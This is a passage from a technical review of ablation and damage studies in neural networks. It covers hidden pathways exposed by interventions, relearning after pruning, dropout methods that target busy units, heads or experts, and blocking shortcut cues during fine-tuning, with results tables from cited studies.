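Ablation may also put a network into a state that never occurs in normal use, so its behavior afterward may reveal little about how it normally works. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) showed that several common interventions move activations away from their normal distribution. The shift is often harmless because later layers may ignore it, but it is a problem when the intervention activates a hidden pathway, one that is inactive on normal inputs.

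Their smallest example is a network with three neurons, which assigns an input to class A if any of them is active. The third neuron is inactive on all the normal inputs. The researchers took an input from class B and added the average difference between the two classes. The network then assigned it to class A, but only because the third neuron had become active. Checking only the answer would suggest that the intervention worked through the network's usual mechanism.

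A completely dormant backup counts as a hidden pathway under this definition. The objection is therefore weaker against the claim that a damaged network has another route than against claims about how the intact network works.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested how easily researchers could detect such cases. They planted hidden pathways in four language models that were silent on every test prompt. They then replaced activations to change the model's answer, and checked whether the new answer depended on a planted pathway. Measuring the distance from normal activations did not help detect these cases. In a task about choosing "he" or "she", interventions that worked through a planted pathway tended to be closer to normal than those that worked through the model's own mechanism.

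A better test was to keep every later neuron within the range it showed in normal runs that gave the same answer, then measure how much of the margin disappeared. This worked well when a planted pathway drove neurons outside their normal range, but it was unreliable when each neuron stayed in range and only the combination of their values was unusual.

In the unmodified models, at most 0.8 percent of successful standard interventions depended on neurons outside their normal range. This is reassuring, but the check caught at most 2.6 percent of the planted pathways that used unusual combinations, and it didn't cover attention heads. The interventions inserted information to change an answer instead of deleting a component, so the 0.8 percent figure may not apply to ablation.

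Gong and colleagues' controls address part of the objection. Similar results with four replacement values make it unlikely that one strange value caused the effect, and the matched wrong groups rule out a general response to disturbance. But every version removes three heads at once, which never happens in normal use.

They also found that weakening the name movers by a quarter increased the size of the backups' output by about 4 percent, while removing them increased it by 15 percent. The increase was roughly linear in between, so the backups' response did not depend on an extreme state. In the intact model, the backups directed nearly six times as much attention to the correct name as other heads did, so they were already reading the right information before any damage.

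### What each pattern of results supports

| Pattern of results | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| The score hardly changes even after the removal of everything known to serve the task | The measure is too coarse, or the task has an unmapped route |
| The part has little direct effect, and removing it does no more harm than removing a matched random part | The part probably didn't matter for these prompts |
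| A second part matters much more once the first is gone, and freezing it lowers the margin further | The second part offsets some of the loss, as a backup or as a suppressor that eases off |
| A second part matters much more once the first is gone, but freezing it changes nothing | The second part may be a backup whose own output stays the same |
| Removing matched wrong sets exposes the same "backups" | The response is to disturbance in general |
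| The effect disappears with another replacement value or with frozen normalisation | The replacement or the rescaling caused it |
| The effect disappears with new wording | The result applies only to the original wording |
| The answer disappears when later neurons have to stay within their normal range | The answer may depend on a route that the intact network doesn't use |

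## Retraining after damage and where the lost function goes

Unlike self-repair, relearning can restore a function that no surviving pathway could perform just after the damage.

In relearning experiments, researchers usually damage part of a network, decide whether that part may learn again, retrain the network, and then look for the components that now carry out the function. The function may return to the damaged part if that part can learn, but it has to come back elsewhere if researchers delete the part or freeze it in its damaged state.

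The recovery can be written as a share of the loss:

share regained = (retrained score − damaged score) / (intact score − damaged score)

A model whose score falls from 90 to 50 and then climbs to 70 has regained half of what it lost. A recovered share above 1 means the retrained network scores higher than the original, so it must have learned something new during retraining.

### Place names in small language models

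Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, trained several small language models to pick out the names of people, places and organisations in text. They ranked each model's neurons by how differently they responded to place names and to other words, set the weights of the top half to zero, and then retrained the models for eight passes through the training data. The table gives F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when a model misses names or labels other words as names. DistilBERT and DistilGPT2 are compact versions of BERT and GPT-2.

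| Model and neurons removed | Intact | Damaged | After 2 passes | After 8 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, place-name neurons | 0.937 | 0.034 | 0.915 | 0.928 |
| DistilGPT2, place-name neurons | 0.434 | 0.385 | 0.454 | 0.507 |
| DistilGPT2, random neurons | 0.443 | 0.219 | 0.330 | 0.453 |

DistilBERT regained 98 percent of the performance it had lost within two passes of retraining. Lo and colleagues took the size of the original drop as proof that they had removed the features the model was using. The DistilGPT2 results make that doubtful, because removing random neurons did far more harm than removing the top-ranked ones. Lo and colleagues did not test random removal in DistilBERT, where losing any half of the neurons might have been just as harmful. The scores also cover every kind of name, so the damage was not confined to place names.

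To find where the function went, the researchers ranked the neurons again after retraining. In DistilBERT, the last layer's share of the neurons that responded most distinctively to place names fell from 22 to 9 percent, while the share two layers earlier rose from 14 to 20 percent. Some of this shift may come from the ranking itself, because deleting the top neurons, many of them in the last layers, moves others up the list even if their responses stay the same. The evidence from DistilGPT2 is even weaker, since the share of these neurons in the intact model's last layer was 26 percent in one count and 7 percent in another.

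Before the damage, one DistilBERT neuron responded most strongly to "1970", "Bronze", "Administrative", "Thoroughbred" and "Egyptian". After two passes of retraining, its top words included "Palestinian", "Venezuelan" and "Damascus", and after eight passes they were "Maltese", "Malaysian", "Bronze", "Egyptian" and "Nordic". The neuron had begun to respond strongly to new words connected with places and still responded to some of the original ones.

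Lo and colleagues suggest that such neurons were already primed to take on the lost function. They compared the words each neuron responded to before the damage and after retraining. In DistilBERT, the neurons that relearned place names most strongly tended to have responded to similar words originally, but the paper warns against drawing a firm link because the scores varied widely. In DistilGPT2, most neurons responded to similar words before and after, whether or not they had relearned place names.

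### Faces in a vision network

In *Competitive Retraining Reveals the Resilience and Reallocation of Functional Specialization*, Miao and Dobs (2025) controlled whether the damaged part could learn again. Their network, a version of VGG16, recognised 1,714 people's faces and 423 kinds of object. In its last pattern-detecting layer, they picked the 20 percent of filters whose removal most harmed face recognition and called them face units. They chose object units the same way. Removing the face units lowered face accuracy from 92.54 to 30.45 percent, and removing the object units lowered object accuracy from 52.34 to 21.19 percent.

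In some runs the researchers removed the face units only at the start of retraining, so the units could learn again. In others they kept the units off throughout. Either way, accuracy on faces returned to its original level or higher, even when they also kept the object units off. Only object recognition got worse, in a network retrained on faces alone, even though its object units were undamaged.

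If a network recovers while the removed units are held off, other units can take over the lost function. When the removed units were free to learn during retraining, Miao and Dobs removed them a second time to test whether the network was using them again. Removing the object units did about as much harm as it had in the original network, so the network was using them again. It relied on the old face units more after retraining on both tasks than after retraining on faces alone. The researchers suggest that a single, fairly easy task has many adequate solutions, but that when two tasks compete for the same layer, returning to the old division of labour is the quickest way to recover. They did not test this explanation separately.

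The researchers also argue that a network whose face units stayed off did not recruit its object units for faces, because removing those object units still harmed object recognition as much as before. But this test measured only object recognition, so it does not rule out that the same units also helped with faces. The researchers did not identify which units had become responsive to faces. The new route might be a small group of specialised units or a small contribution from many, and it might run partly through earlier layers, which were free to change.

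### Grammar and meaning in a mixture-of-experts model

In *Bridging Brains and Models*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025) damaged OLMoE, which has 64 experts in each of its 16 layers, to model language loss after brain injury. They re-initialised one expert at a time to see which ones mattered for grammar and which for meaning. The grammar test checks whether the model gives the correct sentence in a pair a higher probability, so guessing scores 50 percent. The meaning test correlates the model's ratings of how similar two sentences are with human ratings, so a score of 1 is perfect agreement.

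The researchers then re-initialised about 100 of the most important experts for grammar in one copy of the model and about 100 for meaning in another. They spared four experts that were very important for both. They froze the damaged experts and retrained the others on everyday English conversations. Separately, they trained the damaged models on 70 percent of the test items and tested them on the remaining 30 percent.

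| Test | Intact | Damaged | Retrained on conversations | Share regained | Trained on test items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 75.37% | 57.38% | 65.38% | 44% | 98.92% |
| Meaning | 0.569 | 0.089 | 0.210 | 25% | 0.619 |

The conversations contained no grammar exercises, but predicting ordinary sentences requires grammar. About 70 percent of the improvement in grammar came during the first quarter of the conversations. About three quarters of the improvement in meaning came during the last quarter, so meaning might have recovered further with more data.

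The 98.92 percent reflects new learning. The intact model scored only 75.37, so at least 23 points of the result are ability it never had. The training and test sentences were different but of the same kinds, and a model can learn how to score well on such a test. An undamaged model would probably also have scored close to 100 after the same training. The 0.619 for meaning has the same problem on a smaller scale.

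Freezing may also have limited recovery. Wang and colleagues describe updating only the undamaged experts, which implies that the router stayed fixed and kept sending inputs to the damaged ones. The healthy experts would then have had to compensate for the damaged experts' noise as well as replace the lost function.

### An undamaged copy with the same training

None of these three experiments gave an undamaged copy the same extra training, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from repairing the damage and how much would have come from longer training alone. DistilGPT2 trained on the naming task for three passes before the damage and eight more after it. Its score was 0.434 before the damage and 0.507 after retraining, but the increase may only mean that three passes were too few.

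Further training can have a large effect even without damage. Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025), in *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, gave an undamaged GPT-2 small further training on the name task from the self-repair experiments. Three passes raised the margin between the names from about 3.55 to 11.56. The training also changed which heads contributed to the output. One former backup head began to behave like a name mover, and its contribution rose from 0.4 to 1.8. If the researchers had damaged the model first, they might easily have concluded that the damage caused the function to move. An undamaged copy given the same training is therefore needed to support claims about location as well as scores.

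Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) did include this control in *Rescuing Your Pruning*, but for a different kind of removal. They worked with models that answer questions about pictures. These models turn each picture into many tokens, and the team discarded most of the tokens to save compute while leaving the weights in place. They measured how well one model, LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B, could locate an object from a description. The table gives the scores for one discarding method as percentages of the original model's scores.

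| Picture tokens kept | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 150.3 |
| A tenth | 5.2 | 104.7 |

The reduced model appears to recover fully when compared with the original model, but the model that kept all its tokens improved by half with the same training, so the reduced model reached only about 70 percent of what it could have achieved. Because discarding tokens withholds information from the network instead of removing parts of it, the 70 percent figure is weak evidence about pruning weights, though the comparison with an intact model given the same training works the same way for both.

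### A network that never had the function

One control is a network that never had the function. If the damaged network relearns the function no faster than the control learns it, little of the original function can have survived.

*Lost but not erased* (2026) applies this test to speech models that lost their first language through training on a second, rather than through ablation. When retrained on German, models that had once known it reached 70 percent accuracy at predicting the next token in fewer steps than models that had started with English. The German had left traces even though the models could no longer use it. Swapping out the earliest layers shrank the advantage more than swapping out any others, which suggests that most of the useful traces were in those layers.

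When Plaut retrained a damaged reading network on some words, it also improved on words left out of the retraining. This is evidence of the same kind. Both methods can detect surviving knowledge that an ordinary test score misses.

For a pruned language model, the equivalent control is a network of the same shape with random starting weights. In *Small LLMs*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained a model with the design of Llama-3.1-8B on 200 billion tokens, removed half of it, and retrained it on another 50 billion. They compared it with new networks trained on either the same 50 billion tokens or all 250 billion. The table shows average accuracy on eight tests for two of the pruning methods.

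| What the researchers removed | Pruned and retrained | New network, 50 billion tokens | New network, 250 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole layers | 64.4% | 60.7% | 66.2% |
| Individual weights | 68.1% | 61.6% | 67.2% |

With equal retraining, the pruned models did better, so the surviving weights had kept something useful from the original training. The advantage was larger when the researchers removed scattered weights than when they removed whole layers. It shrank as training went on and almost disappeared when they removed about 81 percent of the model. At that point, with only two of the 32 layers left in one version, nearly everything the retrained model could do was newly learned.

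The last column shows the comparison by total training. A new network trained on all 250 billion tokens scored higher than the model that had lost whole layers but slightly lower than the one that had lost individual weights. These differences are only one or two points, so they are weaker evidence than the comparison at equal retraining.

### Recovery training in larger language models

Pruning is normally followed by retraining, which shows how much of the lost function returns at larger scales. Siam, Tausif-Ul-Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Pruning*, removed 35 percent of the feed-forward neurons from models specialised in mathematics and code, choosing those least specific to the model's task. Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, removed about a quarter of the layers from several general models.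 The word problems in the table are school mathematics questions.

| Model and test | Intact | Pruned | Retrained | Share regained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, word problems | 94.5% | 57.9% | 73.8% | 44% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, writing code | 85.4% | 43.3% | 68.3% | 59% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, word problems | 79.3% | 0.9% | 51.5% | 65% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, word problems | 89.4% | 2.1% | 65.2% | 72% |
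| Average of three models, one-digit arithmetic | 72.5% | 29% | 51.1% | 51% |

The first two rows come from Siam and colleagues and the rest from Shrestha and colleagues. The shares can't be used to rank the methods because the models, the damage and the training all differ. The two word-problem scores for retrained general models are the best each model reached at any point in training, so they slightly overstate the recovery. A third model, Mistral-7B, reached only 11.3 percent after retraining, compared with 46.1 percent when intact.

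Shrestha and colleagues partly addressed the missing control by training each pruned copy on answers written by its own intact model. The intact model would probably have gained little from training on its own answers, so most of the copy's gain is likely to be recovery. Recovery was incomplete even when the training problems were of the same type as the test. Ten times as much general training data raised the pruned Qwen2.5-7B's average on tests that require written answers only from 46.8 to 48.0 percent of the intact score. Its results on word problems improved a good deal, but its score on one of the coding tests fell.

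NVIDIA's much larger Minitron project gave a similar result. It removed half the layers of Llama-3.1-8B and retrained the rest on about 94 billion tokens. Shrestha and colleagues tested the published model and found that it still scored far below the original's 58 percent on one-digit arithmetic. They treat this as only suggestive, because the project differed from their own experiments in several ways and the published model lacked the later stages of training.

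Xu and colleagues' results look more encouraging partly because they used multiple-choice tests. Shrestha and colleagues found that a retrained Llama kept about 90 percent of its original performance on such tests but only 63 percent when it had to write the answer itself.

Retraining restores some of a model's ability to answer properly. Salim, Rinartha and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility and Dynamics of LLM Pruning-Recovery Steps*, pruned Llama models by increasing amounts and found that instruction following failed first. With 30 percent removed, the score on one instruction-following test had fallen from 0.74 to 0.41, while knowledge and reasoning declined more gradually. Most of the gains from retraining were in instruction following. Retraining on general instruction data restored mathematics scores slightly better than retraining on mathematics problems, which suggests that part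 of the apparent loss of mathematics was a failure to respond in the expected form.

Siam and colleagues saw an extreme case in which their pruned mathematics model failed to stop or repeated itself in 99.6 percent of its outputs, often after it had already given the right answer. Retraining cut this to 18.1 percent. But such formatting failures cannot explain the whole loss. In the arithmetic test, the model only has to give one digit the highest probability, and Qwen2.5-7B still fell from 96 to 37 percent and recovered only to 74 percent.

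These studies mostly removed the parts that seemed least useful. Siam and colleagues also tried the reverse, removing the 10 percent of neurons most specific to the task. Accuracy collapsed completely, but they did not report retraining that model, so it is unknown whether another pathway could have replaced those neurons.

### How permanent is a removal?

A network may recover a lost function even though the deleted part is gone permanently. Which abilities return or decline depends heavily on the data used in later training. In Miao and Dobs's network, an undamaged ability declined because retraining left it out, and a damaged one came back because retraining included it. The data need not target the lost function directly, since grammar partly returned after training on everyday conversations.

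Where a lost function returns also depends on whether the original components still exist. Chhabra and colleagues damaged GPT-2 small by training it to give the wrong name, and after five passes the margin had fallen from 3.55 to −11.06. When they retrained the model on correct sentences, the original heads resumed their roles, more strongly than before. A function that has only been suppressed or overwritten can therefore return by its old pathway. This is impossible when the components have been deleted, but in the smaller networks others took over after brief training.

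Researchers who claim to have permanently removed a function should try to retrain it, and compare how fast the network relearns it with how fast a network that never had it learns it. The most lasting losses in these studies came from removing a quarter or more of a model's layers, which also harmed many other abilities. None of the studies found a way to remove a single function so that the loss lasted through retraining and the rest of the model was unharmed.

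## Damage during training, from random dropout to the busiest units

Researchers can also damage a network while it is still learning. This should make the finished network depend less on any one part, but the network has to learn with less than its full capacity.

### Random dropout

Dropout removes a new random set of units for each training example. In *Dropout* (2014), Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues describe a general version that keeps each unit with a chosen probability p and passes gradients only through the surviving units. After training, they multiplied the outgoing weights by p, which is the halving described earlier when p is 0.5. Standard software now divides the surviving outputs by p during training instead, so the finished network needs no correction.

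Without dropout, a unit can learn to correct the mistakes of a few others, which may work on the training examples but fail on new ones. Srivastava and colleagues compare this to a conspiracy of fifty people, which is more likely to fail than ten conspiracies of five. If each person turns up 90 percent of the time, all fifty will be there 0.5 percent of the time, while a group of five will be complete 59 percent of the time.

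A network could also survive dropout by keeping several copies of each unit, but this would be wasteful. With p = 0.5, it would need seven copies to bring the chance of losing them all below 1 percent. The researchers expected units to learn different features instead, each useful alongside a random selection of others, so a network trained with dropout need not contain duplicates of every unit.

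Dropout lowered error rates in early tests. The best published result for networks without special knowledge of images was 160 errors on 10,000 handwritten digits. Hinton and colleagues cut this to about 130 by dropping half the hidden units, and to about 110 by also dropping a fifth of the pixels. On photographs in 1,000 categories, dropout in one layer lowered the error rate from 48.6 to 42.4 percent. The gain was smaller for sorting news articles by topic, where the error rate fell from 31.05 to 29.62 percent.

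These results show that the networks handled new examples better, but not that they could cope with losing a busy part. Dropout made no improvement when Srivastava and colleagues trained a digit network on only 100 or 500 images, because the network could memorise so few images even with units missing. The benefit grew with more data, then shrank as overfitting became less of a problem.

In 2016, researchers extended dropout to whole layers, a method called stochastic depth. The residual stream makes this simple because a skipped layer adds nothing to it. Skipping a layer also saves computing time, which zeroing scattered units usually does not.

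### Excitation Dropout

Random dropout removes busy units no more often than idle ones. Zunino, Bargal and colleagues (2018), in *Excitation Dropout*, made a unit more likely to drop out the more it contributed to the right answer. They wanted the network to learn alternative paths while its usual one was temporarily damaged. Their method has five steps:

1. Run an image through the network.
2. Trace the correct answer back to a chosen layer, which gives each unit in that layer a share of the decision.
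3. Convert each share into a probability of keeping the unit, and draw at random whether it stays.
4. Run the network again from that layer onwards, with the dropped units set to zero.
5. Update the weights in the usual way.

The second step uses excitation backpropagation, which assigns all the credit for the decision to the correct answer and works backwards. It divides each unit's credit among the units that feed it, in proportion to their activation times the connecting weight, ignoring negative weights. Suppose two units feed the correct answer, one with activation 3 and weight 1, the other with activation 1 and weight 2. Their products are 3 and 2, so they receive 60 and 40 percent of the credit.

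The probability of keeping a unit is:

keep = 1 − [(1 − P) × (N − 1) × s] / [((1 − P) × N − 1) × s + P]

Here s is the unit's share, N is the number of units in the layer, and P is the probability of keeping each unit when all shares are equal. With N = 10 and P = 0.5, the formula becomes 1 − 4.5s / (4s + 0.5). A share of 0.3 gives 1 − 1.35 / 1.7, or about 0.21.

| Share of the decision | Probability of keeping the unit |
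|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 0.68 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 0.3 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 0 |

The number of units dropped depends on how evenly they contribute to the decision. In a layer of ten units that contribute equally, the method drops five on average, but if one unit accounts for the whole decision, the method drops only that one. In a larger layer, even a unit with a small share is likely to be dropped. With 2,048 units and P = 0.5, a unit that accounts for 1.1 percent of the decision drops out about 96 percent of the time.

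Zunino and colleagues trained a small image network with five main layers and applied dropout to the fourth. They compared their method with standard dropout and with Curriculum Dropout, which picks units at random but drops more of them as training goes on. The table shows accuracy on three sets of images.

| Image set | Standard, 50% dropped | Standard, 75% dropped | Curriculum Dropout | Excitation Dropout, P = 0.5 |
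|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 80.13% | 81.19% | 80.03% | 81.94% |
| CIFAR-100 | 50.36% | 51.64% | 50.74% | 52.04% |
| Caltech-256 | 28.73% | 32.51% | 28.91% | 35.77% |

Excitation Dropout scored highest on all three datasets. On CIFAR-10, it led Curriculum Dropout by 1.91 points but standard dropout at the higher rate by only 0.75, so part of its apparent advantage came from the dropout rate. On Caltech-256, which has only 50 training images per category, it still led by more than three points.

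Dropping idle units seems to help much less. Adaptive Dropout, which tends to remove units with low activation, reached 76.82 percent on CIFAR-10, about the same as the network's 76.91 percent without dropout. The methods also differ in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

The network also spread its work across more units. On CIFAR-100, an average of 943 of the layer's 2,048 units were active after training with Excitation Dropout, compared with 453 after standard dropout. The largest share of the work held by any one unit was 0.5 percent with Excitation Dropout, compared with 1.1 percent with standard dropout and 1.2 percent with Curriculum Dropout.

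To test resilience, Zunino and colleagues switched off units in trained networks and measured the probability of the correct answer. It fell more slowly in networks trained with Excitation Dropout, whether they removed units at random or started with the most important. When they started with the most important, they kept removing units until a set fraction of the decision was gone. A network that spread the decision evenly across its units therefore lost more of them than one that relied on a few, so its slower decline is better evidence that the remaining units could still produce the correct answer.

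The method took about 24 percent longer per training step than standard dropout. Activation Dropout, a version that needs less computation, replaces the traced share with the unit's share of the layer's total activation. It scored 81.33 percent on CIFAR-10 and 35.29 percent on Caltech-256, so most of the gain over standard dropout at the same rate did not require tracing the decision. Activation size predicted importance poorly in the language model that Shilov and colleagues studied, but the layer here is close to the output of a much simpler network.

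All these networks are small or old by current standards. The larger ones that Zunino and colleagues tested, AlexNet and two versions of VGG, date from 2012 and 2014. Their results show that targeted damage can spread the work in one layer of an image classifier across more units, but they are weak evidence about large transformers.

### Masking the busiest attention heads

A similar experiment on transformers had a less encouraging result. In *Alleviating the Inequality of Attention Heads for Neural Machine Translation*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2020) started from the finding that translation models depend heavily on a few attention heads. They suspected that some heads happen to receive more useful updates early in training, so the model comes to rely on them and leaves the others undertrained.

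The HeadMask method came in two versions. One masks 18 of the model's 144 heads at random for each batch of sentences. The other first runs the batch forwards and backwards without changing any weights, and scores each head by how strongly the loss would respond to switching it off. It then masks the 18 highest-scoring heads, runs the batch again and updates the weights.

The table gives BLEU scores. The Chinese row averages three test sets.

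| Translation | No masking | 18 busiest masked | 18 random masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese to English | 44.39 | 44.76 | 45.08 |
| Romanian to English | 32.17 | 32.95 | 32.85 |
| Vietnamese to English | 26.49 | 26.36 | 26.85 |
| Turkish to English | 17.29 | 17.48 | 17.56 |
| English to Romanian | 31.98 | 32.47 | 32.64 |
| English to Vietnamese | 28.07 | 28.06 | 28.46 |
| English to Turkish | 15.74 | 16.10 | 16.16 |

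Masking the busiest heads raised the score by an average of 0.29 points, and masking random heads raised it by 0.50. Random masking did better in every translation direction except Romanian to English. The differences are small, and the paper reports no significance tests, but these results give no reason to prefer masking the busiest heads for translation quality.

Targeted masking evened out the heads' importance much more than random masking did. For Chinese to English, the variance of the importance scores fell from 77.28 to 33.21 with random masking and to 9.13 with targeted masking. This more even distribution made the targeted models more resilient when the researchers removed the most important heads after training, but random masking produced better translations with all heads in place.

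Sun and colleagues suggest that always masking the most important heads may be too harsh. One possible reason is that the busiest heads are masked in every update, so the model is never trained to use them with the other heads, although it uses all of them when it translates. With random masking, each head is active in seven out of eight batches. Excitation Dropout also removes its busiest units most of the time, but it chooses them separately for each image, from a layer where no unit contributes much more than 1 percent of the decision.

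### Language models that see their data once

Early language models such as BERT and GPT-2 used dropout at a rate of 10 percent, but many later ones left it out. These later models were trained on an enormous amount of text, most of it only once, so they had little chance to memorise it.

Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025), in *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, tested whether this was the right choice. They trained versions of BERT and Pythia, with up to 1.4 billion weights, with and without dropout. Both kinds of model had a higher loss when trained with dropout. The Pythia models also did worse at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, and the BERT models did worse at finding answers in a passage, even though every BERT model used dropout in the short training for that task. Using dropout for only the first 35 percent of training was still worse than not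 using it.

Dropout also made facts harder to change. The researchers tried to replace facts in the BERT models with false ones, then checked whether the models gave the new answers when the wording changed. MEND, which edits the weights, worked more often in models trained without dropout. They found no significant difference with ReFT, which adjusts activations.

Liu and colleagues suggest that dropout leads a model to store several independent copies of a fact, so an edit may miss some of them. That would be a drawback of alternative pathways, but the researchers did not look for the copies. The models trained with dropout were also weaker overall, which might itself have made them harder to edit. Networks can also have backups without dropout, since Chinchilla was trained without it and still compensated for damage.

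The way dropout ends may matter. In *STLM Engineering Report*, Hillier, Guertler and colleagues (2024) trained much smaller models on a large collection of web text. Perplexity was 2.29 without dropout, 2.34 with a constant rate of 10 percent, and 2.33 when dropout stopped abruptly early in training. It was lowest, at 2.26, when the rate declined gradually to zero over the same early period. Liu and colleagues also stopped dropout abruptly, which may help explain why early dropout did not work for them. The differences are small, though, and Hillier and colleagues did not show that the benefit holds for larger models.

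### Experts with almost no weight

Low-ranked parts can also be essential. Cook, Akarca and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Like Processing Pathways Form in Models With Heterogeneous Experts*, built small three-layer mixture-of-experts models. Each layer had one recurrent network of 16 neurons, another of 32, and a connection that passed the input straight through. A router weighted these three options at every time step. The models learned 82 short tasks of the kind neuroscientists use, such as responding to one signal and ignoring another.

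The models averaged 98.2 percent accuracy, but this fell to 16.4 percent when the researchers blocked every expert with a weight below 2.5 percent. Experts with low weights evidently still mattered. Their outputs may have been large enough to affect the result even after the router scaled them down, and small errors can build up over time in a recurrent network.

The researchers then trained new models with expert dropout, which randomly removes experts that have a low weight w:

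drop = β × (1 − w / 0.1), if w is below 0.1

Experts with a weight of 10 percent or more always stay. With β = 0.8, an expert with a weight of 5 percent drops out 40 percent of the time, and one with a weight close to zero drops out almost 80 percent of the time.

After this training, blocking low-weight experts lowered accuracy from about 86 percent to between 74 and 78 percent (the paper gives two slightly different sets of figures). The models were far more resilient to blocking, but with no experts blocked they were about 12 points less accurate than models trained without dropout.

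Expert dropout removes the least used experts, which trains the main pathway to work without them. This is useful to engineers who plan to delete rarely used experts. Excitation Dropout instead removes the busiest units, so that other parts of the network are trained to do their work in case the busiest parts might be lost.

In a further test, Cook and colleagues removed the largest expert from each layer. Their final model could still do simple tasks but became much worse at difficult ones, while a model without their changes fell almost to chance on all tasks. The final model had also trained with a penalty for using large experts, so dropout was not the only possible cause of the difference.

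### When the cost is worth paying

The evidence for ordinary dropout is strongest when training repeats the same data many times. Hillier and colleagues trained their small models on Simple English Wikipedia, which is small enough that the models started to overfit. Constant dropout lowered perplexity from 2.26 to 1.88 and raised accuracy on a grammar test from 65 to 69 percent. The same dropout rate had made perplexity slightly worse on the larger collection.

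Repeating training text is becoming more common because the supply of new text grows more slowly than demand. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured how quickly repeated text loses its value in models with up to 361 million weights. A token in the second pass was worth 87 to 102 percent of a new one. The average value of repeated tokens fell to half after four or five passes in models trained on up to 20 tokens per weight, and after about ten passes at 300 tokens per weight. Dropout therefore has little overfitting to prevent in the second pass, but could help much more by the tenth.

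Chai and Xiong randomly varied how the model splits words into tokens, so that repeated text looks slightly different each time. This method is related to dropout of units, which they did not test, and it helped only when there was a lot of repetition. *Entropy-Guided Token Dropout* (2025) reports that 30 passes over a small set of mathematical texts were much better than one, although too many passes eventually made the model worse. It proposes dropping selected tokens to delay that decline. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) lists well-tuned dropout among the known remedies for overfitting on repeated data, but investigates changes to the training task. These studies make dropout a reasonable choice for heavily repeated data, but they do not show how much it would help a large current model.

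Dropout can also be worthwhile when engineers plan to run a model with some of its layers missing. In *Don't Drop Dropout*, Elhoushi, Pretko and colleagues (2026) trained language models with up to 8.2 billion weights while randomly skipping whole layers. The best schedule never skipped the first layer, skipped deeper layers more often, and reduced the skipping rate to zero over the course of training. In a model with 3.9 billion weights, the last layer started with an 80 percent chance of being skipped. The average rate across all layers and all of training was 20 percent, which saved about a fifth of the compute.

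| Model with 3.9 billion weights | Trained without dropout | Trained with layer dropout |
|---|---|---|
| Loss with all layers | 1.732 | 1.745 |
| Loss with every other layer skipped | 6.446 | 2.129 |
| Loss with the last quarter of layers skipped | 3.834 | 2.143 |

Training with layer dropout barely changed how the model performed with all its layers in place. With every second layer removed, the model trained without layer dropout was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 630 equally likely tokens, compared with about eight for the model trained with it. The model trained with layer dropout still tolerated missing layers even though almost no dropout was used towards the end of its training.

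The schedule accounts for part of this success. In a model with 906 million weights, a constant 20 percent rate in every layer raised the loss from 1.953 to 2.008. With the better schedule and the same reduction in compute, the loss rose only to 1.983. At an average rate of 5 percent, the loss was 1.951, effectively the same as without dropout. This does not contradict the findings of Liu and colleagues, because they dropped individual activations and did not phase out the damage.

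A model that tolerates missing layers is not necessarily a good small model once shortened. With half its layers skipped, the 3.9-billion-weight model had a slightly higher loss than the 2.110 of an ordinary model with only 503 million weights. Anyone who needs only a small model would do better to train one, at least if they do not plan to retrain the shortened model. Elhoushi and colleagues left such retraining for future work.

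The resilience is more useful when the full model remains available. In self-speculative decoding, the model skips some of its layers to draft several tokens quickly, then uses all its layers to check them. This speeds up text generation by a factor of 1.54 for the model trained with dropout and 1.02 for the ordinary one. Because of the check, the drafts do not lower the quality of the final text.

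Whether to train with dropout depends on how likely damage is. In the models that Cook and colleagues built, dropout lowers accuracy by about 12 points when every expert is available and raises it by about 60 points when the low-weight experts are blocked. These effects cancel out on average if blocking happens about one time in six. If it is rarer than that, the ordinary model is more accurate on average, but dropout is still the better choice if a single severe failure would be harmful enough to justify lower accuracy the rest of the time.

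## Blocking an unwanted route during fine-tuning

Researchers can block a route during training when it leads to a solution that fits the training data perfectly but that they do not want. They usually do this during fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples. If the block works, the model learns another way to do the task and keeps using it after the researchers remove the block.

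### Why training favours the easy cue

Suppose a small network learns to tell cats from dogs using images in which every cat is orange and every dog is grey. The network receives a colour input of 3 for orange and −3 for grey, and an ear-shape input of 1 for a cat and −1 for a dog. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results, and answers "cat" if the total is positive.

Both weights start at zero. Each training step changes a weight in proportion to the size of its input, so the colour weight grows three times as fast as the ear-shape weight. By the time an orange cat scores 4, which corresponds to a probability of 98 percent, colour contributes 3.6 of the 4 points. The updates to both weights shrink with the error, and by then they are less than 4 percent of their initial size. The ear-shape weight therefore stays small, although ear shape alone could have solved the task.

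| Training | Colour weight | Ear-shape weight | Score of an orange cat | Score of a grey cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cues available | 1.2 | 0.4 | 4 | −3.2 |
| Colour blocked, then restored after training | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The first network misclassifies a grey cat as a dog. The second classifies it correctly, even with colour restored, because its colour weight never grew. However, the second network needs ten times as much training to reach the same score.

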